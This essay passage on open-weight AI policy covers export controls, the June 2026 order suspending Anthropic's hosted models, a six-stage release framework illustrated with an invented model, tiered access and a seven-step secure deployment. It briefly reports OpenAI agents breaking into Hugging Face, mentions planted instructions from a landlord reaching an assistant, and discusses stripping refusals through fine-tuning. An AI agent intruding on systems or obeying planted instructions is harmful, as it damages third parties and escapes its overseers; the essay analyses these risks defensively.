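Llama's earlier weights stayed in circulation after Meta's departure from open releases, and other developers were ready to replace it. AI Central counts five other major companies with competitive open-weight models, and argues that losing Meta a year earlier might have severely weakened the field. Meta's departure should have done more damage if years of free Llama releases had locked everyone into its models. Openness seems to have prevented Meta from dominating open models, but to have done little to reduce its control over distribution. Large companies are also prominent among the alternatives.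 The three model families that SentinelLABS found most often on exposed servers came from Meta, Alibaba and Google.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, whose access to chips depends partly on US government decisions. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have got around the ban by renting the chips in other countries. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies them with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia.

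Some developers are trying to reduce this dependence. According to AI Central, Z.ai trained GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. This shows that a Chinese developer can train a competitive model without Nvidia, but not that Huawei can supply enough chips for every developer. A field that switched from Nvidia to Huawei would also still depend on very few suppliers.

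On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict the remote rental of chips in overseas data centres. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must identify who is using their chips. Sellers also face extra licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion.

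The rule came as American AI companies were also trying to stop Chinese developers from using their models' outputs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the developers as under pressure from both.

None of this affects the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. The American government cannot easily take those away, but it may be able to delay K3's successor. Open release has moved power away from both Moonshot AI and the American government for users who want today's model, but users who need a steady supply of new models still depend on companies that need chips.

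These events support the claim that openness leaves most of the concentration of power in place. There is less evidence that openness makes it worse, but there is some in the chip market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose by 40%, and lists the popularity of open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 among the causes, alongside booming demand for Anthropic's closed models. Every organisation that runs its own copy of an open model needs chips, and Nvidia sells most of them.

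### The value of being able to leave

Supporters of open weights can still point out that a provider cannot withdraw a downloaded model, raise its price or limit its use, as it can with a model offered through an API. AI Central gives the example of two Claude models that Anthropic had just retired from its API. Every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working, while organisations running open-weight models on their own machines had no such deadline.

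Chips can still become more expensive. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Somebody running a small model on their own laptop would not notice. Somebody renting chips to run K3 might, but could look for another supplier and keep using the same model.

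Being able to switch hosts can help customers even if they never do it. Suppose the charity pays a host $12,000 a year for an open-weight model, a rival charges the same, and moving would take $1,000 of staff time. If the host raises its price by more than $1,000, the charity saves money within a year by leaving. If the charity used a closed model instead, moving to a different one might cost $5,000, because it would have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests. The provider could therefore charge up to $5,000 more than a competitor before losing the charity's business. These figures are invented, but switching between hosts of the same weights should generally be cheaper than switching models.

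Competition also limits what each host can charge. If seven companies sell access to identical weights, a host that keeps a large profit margin risks being undercut. This gives some support to the July letter's claim about competition. But competition between hosts can't remove the cost of chips, or the fee that Moonshot AI negotiates with larger hosts. Customers may benefit when hosts' profit margins fall, but a 20% rise in chip rents will probably still raise the prices they pay.

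### The order of June 2026

The American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 is the clearest recent case of a government cutting off access to closed models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order, which arrived on 12 June, required the company to suspend access by any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

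The government did not publish the order, so much of what is known about it comes from Anthropic. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it privately tell a company that an export licence is required. The department has often used this power over chip sales to China, but it had never before applied it to every foreigner in the world.

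Some politicians abroad called the order a kill switch. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when other people control infrastructure, they can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal, and called for more digital autonomy in Europe.

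The order does support the case for open weights. The government could stop foreigners from using Fable 5 by writing to one company, but it could not have stopped them from using a model already on thousands of computers abroad. The government was concerned about a technique for getting Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that Kimi K2.7, a less capable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the one exploit in the report. Kimi's users therefore kept this ability when Fable 5's customers lost it.

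It is weaker evidence that open weights would have spared those customers much trouble. Anthropic had released the two models only three days before, and its other models stayed available, so most customers could return to what they had used the previous week. Those who needed Fable 5's full ability could not have replaced it with a download, because no open-weight model was as good at the time. K3, which came closer to matching it, was released a month later.

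Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, also said that Europe lacks a ready alternative. In Birchall (2026), *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, Warner advises companies to treat independence as a matter of degree and to keep control of the parts that matter most. Many companies will accept some dependence. Birchall cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in the UK, while 43% said cost and performance outweighed such concerns.

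A customer who left Anthropic for an open-weight model would also need somewhere to run it. Nolan cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and official European figures that the EU gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. A French hospital that moved from Fable 5 to K3 on an American cloud would no longer depend on an American model, but it would still depend on a company that has to obey American orders. The hospital would gain most if it used European servers or its own, or chose a model small enough to run on hardware it already had. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, recommends that Europe concentrate on smaller models instead of trying to match the largest American ones.

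### Who decides?

Seger and colleagues argue that governance should take precedence over the other three goals. Wider use can conflict with safety, for example, and somebody has to decide how to balance them. If a company decides alone, its model may reach millions of people who had no say in the decision. *Democratising AI* therefore treats broader access to AI as separate from broader control over it.

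Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 let more people use the model, but the company alone decided whether to train it, who could test it early and when to publish the weights. The volunteer in the small software project got a powerful tool, but so did criminals who might attack that project, and the volunteer had no say in either. Anthropic was just as free to withhold the weights of Mythos Preview.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can reject the developer's later changes. If the developer changes the model's political answers or removes a feature, they can keep using the old version. A hospital or a city council could also let its staff or residents decide how to adapt its copy. Users of a closed model have these forms of control only if the provider allows it.

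But when everyone controls their own copy of a model, it is harder for a society to enforce a decision about all the copies. Artzi suggests that governments may find it easier to regulate and certify a stable group of large companies, and that it is useful to have somebody to hold liable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI. If the attacker had been running an altered copy of an open-weight model, Hugging Face might never have found out whom to blame. Spreading control over how models are used can therefore weaken democratic governance, even though it also limits the power of large companies.

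Governments also have power over open models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which normally writes American export rules, may not have written the one on remote access to chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Alexander, who sympathises with the yeomen, expects governments to panic and ban open-weight AI after the first serious disaster. Downloaded copies would still run after such a ban, but the charity could not lawfully use its copy or buy access to another from a reputable host.

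## What must be added to open release, and by whom?

A ban stops only people who obey it. Most other measures that could accompany open release are narrower, and each depends on someone able to carry it out. Z.ai could test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but it can't put a login on the housing charity's server. The charity would have to do that itself, and it has no way to remove information about hacking from a model.

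| Harm | Who can act | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities in the weights | The developer, before release | Filter the training data, test altered copies, delay or withhold the weights | Tests can reveal danger but cannot prove safety |
| Imitation or infected models | The platform that distributes them | Confirm who publishes a model, scan the files, remove bad ones | Removal does not reach copies people already have |
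| Servers open to strangers | Makers of inference servers | Require a login by default | Operators can switch it off, and old installations remain |
| Leaked credentials, excessive permissions, missing updates | The operator | A secure deployment, described below | It takes time and skill that a small organisation may lack |
| Fraud or hacking with an obedient model | Companies that host models, and the police | Check customers, monitor requests, prosecute | A criminal can run the model privately |
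| Control of compute by a few companies | Governments | Pay for shared computing centres, enforce competition law | Few companies make the chips |

Platforms such as Hugging Face can check a model once for everyone who downloads it there. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention a commercial scanner, Guardian, that has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that when a platform takes down a harmful model, the developer can make that model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. But Casper and colleagues point out that platforms struggle to find the models that break their rules, partly because there are so many and because testing altered copies takes a lot of compute.

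Makers of inference servers could prevent many exposures by having their software refuse outside connections until the operator sets a password. Ollama's developers have so far left password checks to a separate proxy.

### One model through the November framework

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for deciding whether and how to release a powerful open-weight model. It is adapted from a more general framework of July 2026. Many of the safeguards in the July version, such as checking customers and filtering their requests, assume that the developer controls access to the model. The new version has six stages, illustrated here with an invented model called Heron. Heron is unusually good at writing code, and its developer wants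 to publish the weights.

The developer first identifies the risks. Criminals could fine-tune Heron for hacking. Well-meaning users could weaken its refusals by accident, because even fine-tuning on harmless examples sometimes does this. A flaw in Heron would also spread to every product that other companies build on it, and each company would have to install the fix itself.

Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The Hugging Face intrusion gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI could stop all use of the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, which it could not have done if others had held copies.

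The next stage is to set thresholds. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning of one. To decide where the lines for Heron should be, the developer considers four things:

- Deployment environment: where people will run Heron, and what oversight they will have.
- Threat source: who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and expertise as the developer.
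- Enabling capability: what Heron could do after a skilled team had altered it.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm, for instance by repairing software quickly.

Heron crosses a threshold if it creates more danger than society can absorb. The developer can't rely on most people lacking the skill to remove Heron's safeguards, because one professional team can remove them for everyone.

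The third stage, risk analysis, consists largely of tests. Suppose Heron builds a working exploit in 3% of attempts as trained, and in 12% after the developer's staff have removed its refusals and trained it further on hacking. The best existing open-weight model succeeds in 5% of attempts after the same treatment. Publishing Heron would therefore raise the success rate available to attackers by seven percentage points. If the developer had tested only the unaltered Heron, it might have compared 3% with 5% and concluded that the release would add nothing.

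The amount of testing depends on how Heron compares with the best closed models. If it is better, Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simplified tests.

In the fourth stage, the developer uses the results to place Heron in one of three zones. Green means the risk is broadly acceptable even from maliciously altered copies, so the developer can publish the weights. Red means the developer suspends the release. Heron's results put it in the yellow zone, where the developer can give access to vetted researchers, offer an API while it decides about the weights, or widen access in steps.

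The fifth stage is mitigation. Heron is already trained, so the developer would have to retrain it from scratch to benefit from filtering the training data. The developer can publish a guard model, which screens requests and answers. Anyone can switch it off, but it gives honest operators a starting point. The developer can also let the makers of browsers and other important software use Heron two months before everyone else. If they fix most of the flaws it finds, society becomes more resilient, and Heron could move into the green zone without any change to its weights.

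The last stage, governance, covers who remains responsible. The developer needs people with the authority to stop the release, and it should publish its test results and repeat the tests whenever it changes the training or gives the model new tools. Hosts and companies that adapt Heron need their own procedures. A licence that forbids certain uses is weak protection because the restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads an altered copy. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Tse and colleagues do not settle who should be responsible for harm from a modified model.

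Their procedure covers the right questions, especially about altered copies. But it combines the four considerations by overall judgement rather than by a formula, so two careful developers could put Heron in different zones. The developer also judges its own model. Z.ai helped write the framework, which presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access. The 11-day head start in that release may be enough time to test a model, but hardly enough to fix the flaws testers find.

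### Tiers of access

*Beyond the Binary* puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Most current models could remain open to everyone. If a model is more dangerous but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

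In this proposal, government bodies such as AISI would develop tests and thresholds with specialists in fields like chemical weapons, rather than leaving developers to set the standards alone. Governments would turn the standards into policy. One advantage would be that different developers' models are judged consistently. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, after an update that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard existed for judging both models.

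Restricted downloads can leak. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it limits researchers to what the developer allows.

The demand for evidence of safety is also hard to meet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If governments required proof of safety, developers might never be able to publish an advanced model. A workable standard would have to state how much remaining risk is acceptable, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

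### Sixteen unsolved problems

Both proposals also rely on methods that do not yet work well. Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems in 2026. Four concern tests of altered models, and three each concern training data, tamper-resistant training, staged deployment, and tracing models after release. A developer can see from this list how much confidence to have in each safeguard, but it is a research agenda and does not cover whether to publish a particular model.

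Tests of altered models are one example of what must be added to open release. AISI's researchers consider full-access audits and filtering the training data the two most important measures for open-weight models. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had deliberately fine-tuned it to be harmful before release and reported how it behaved. An attacker can also compress a model, merge it with another or edit its weights directly, and researchers do not yet know which combinations of attacks a developer needs to test.

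Some of the problems concern letting people run part of a model without giving them all of it. In split deployment, the user's computer runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can still cut off access. But the two computers have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another method would encrypt the whole model so that it works only on inputs the developer has approved. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

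Tracing has made more progress. Researchers can compare two sets of weights to estimate whether one model descends from the other. A platform could use this method to recognise a renamed copy of a model it had removed. The method would be less useful to the victim of an attack, because the victim normally sees what the attacker's model did but does not have its weights.

### A secure deployment, in order

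An operator can do much more with existing methods. If the charity decides to run an open-weight model, its technician can prevent or limit most of the ordinary failures in seven steps:

1. Verify the download. The technician follows the link on the developer's own website and compares the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. This prevents the charity from installing an imitation, like the false copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, but it cannot reveal a backdoor in the genuine weights.
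2. Restrict the network. The inference server accepts connections only from the charity's own application, and the technician tries to reach it from an outside connection to make sure. This keeps out strangers who scan the internet for open servers.
3. Require a login. Each caseworker has a separate account, and the database password stays on the server, out of the web page's code. If someone gets onto the charity's network, they still can't use the model, and the technician can close one stolen account without locking out everyone else.
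4. Limit permissions. The assistant can read only the files that the caseworker using it may see, and it can't send email. A landlord's planted instructions then have much less effect, and so does a stolen account.
5. Install updates. The technician keeps a list of the software and its versions, and checks for security fixes every week. This habit would have protected the charity from the Bleeding Llama flaw in time.
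6. Keep logs. The server records who used the assistant, which files it opened and any change to its list of models. The technician stores these records on another machine, behind a login, so that an intruder cannot erase them and they do not become a leak of their own, as DeepSeek's did.
7. Rehearse a response. The staff practise disconnecting the server, replacing every password and restoring a clean copy. They also decide who will answer an alert at a weekend and which model they could use to analyse the logs. This reduces delays like those at Hugging Face.

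The technician should complete the first four steps before caseworkers start using the assistant. Strangers can find an open server within hours, so adding the login a week later could easily be too late. A charity without a technician can pay a hosting company to look after the inference server, but it would still have to do the rest itself.

These seven steps protect the operator and the people whose data it holds, but they don't protect people from being defrauded by the operator, because a fraudster can follow all of them.

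### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some technical documentation requirements if they release the models under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. K3's licence may not qualify, because it requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement.

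The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. A common estimate of this number is six times the parameters active for each token times the number of training tokens. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens (6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10^25). Developers of models above the threshold, whether open or closed, must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

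A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, so the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the companies that will use the model.

Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, abilities or systemic risk. The charity that adapted a model for housing law would be very unlikely to qualify as a provider. A group that removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3 might qualify, but an anonymous group is unlikely to file incident reports.

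### What American export controls can reach

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* discusses mandatory staged release and government approval before publication, but the agency recommended neither then. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

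In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and certain closed models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule excluded published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. CAISI's tests of K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026 were the kind of monitoring that NTIA had recommended, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for an alarming result to lead to a restriction.

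Export regulations generally do not apply to unclassified software or technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, including by downloading it from a public website. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists exceptions for some encryption software and for files ready to use in making guns. A developer that releases its weights more cautiously can face more regulation. Export controls could still apply if it gives the weights only to selected foreign researchers, because it has not published them, but they generally would not apply if it posts the same weights for everyone.

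Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Compute is one of them. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips requires overseas data centres to have a licence to use advanced American chips if they supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), but it does not affect an American criminal who has already downloaded GLM-5.3.

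The government could also put a developer on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. A listing would mainly make it harder for the developer to buy chips. As of October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight company over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an approach that relies instead on technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchases, and support for American open models.

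To control the weights themselves, the government would have to act before publication. Just Security objects that developers would then need to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access without doing much about misuse inside the United States. Such control also raises a constitutional difficulty. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free speech protections regardless.

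China may be the first to restrict the publication of weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, ranging from advanced large models to agents (Chan, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026). The draft would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). This is almost the reverse of American policy in June, when the government stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's hosted models but its regulations did not restrict published weights. If China treats a public release of weights as deployment abroad, the controls could prevent some future releases by Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

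Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims, and argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act. But none of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 stopped Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox, so hosts would have to check their customers more carefully before governments could rely on them.

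### Small developers and uncertain forecasts

Reviews and audits required before release cost money. A large company can set up a review committee and pay for an outside audit, while a university group may have to choose between an audit and the compute for its next model. If every developer had the same duties, large companies might publish most of the models still released openly, which would reduce the competition that open release creates.

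The forecasts behind these duties are also uncertain. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biology. Other open-weight models did about as well. A cautious reader could take these results as a reason to withhold the model, while another could reply that releasing it would add little.

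Thresholds address much of the complaint about cost. Tse and colleagues apply their full procedure only to models near the frontier, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. The EU's limit also leaves out smaller projects. Even if Ai2 had trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on all 9 trillion tokens it released, training would have taken about 1.7 × 10^24 calculations, roughly a sixth of the limit. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that this does not justify exempting them from duties to reduce risk. With a threshold, a government can avoid a ban and still impose those duties on the models above it.

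Choosing the threshold is harder. Because GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, a compute threshold would probably have treated them alike. A threshold relative to the best closed models would have separated them better, but it rises as those models improve. A model that needed an outside audit last year might need only simple tests today, even though it could do just as much harm. Lighter testing makes sense if equally capable models are already available. But small increases in risk from many releases can add up, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

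Thresholds do not make the forecasts more certain. Zhang suggests that developers at least describe the attacker they have in mind before testing, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. For example, a developer might find that a model gives no useful help to three students with $10,000 and a month. The developer still wouldn't know whether the model could help a state laboratory, and if it publishes the weights it has to consider both, because it can't choose who downloads them.
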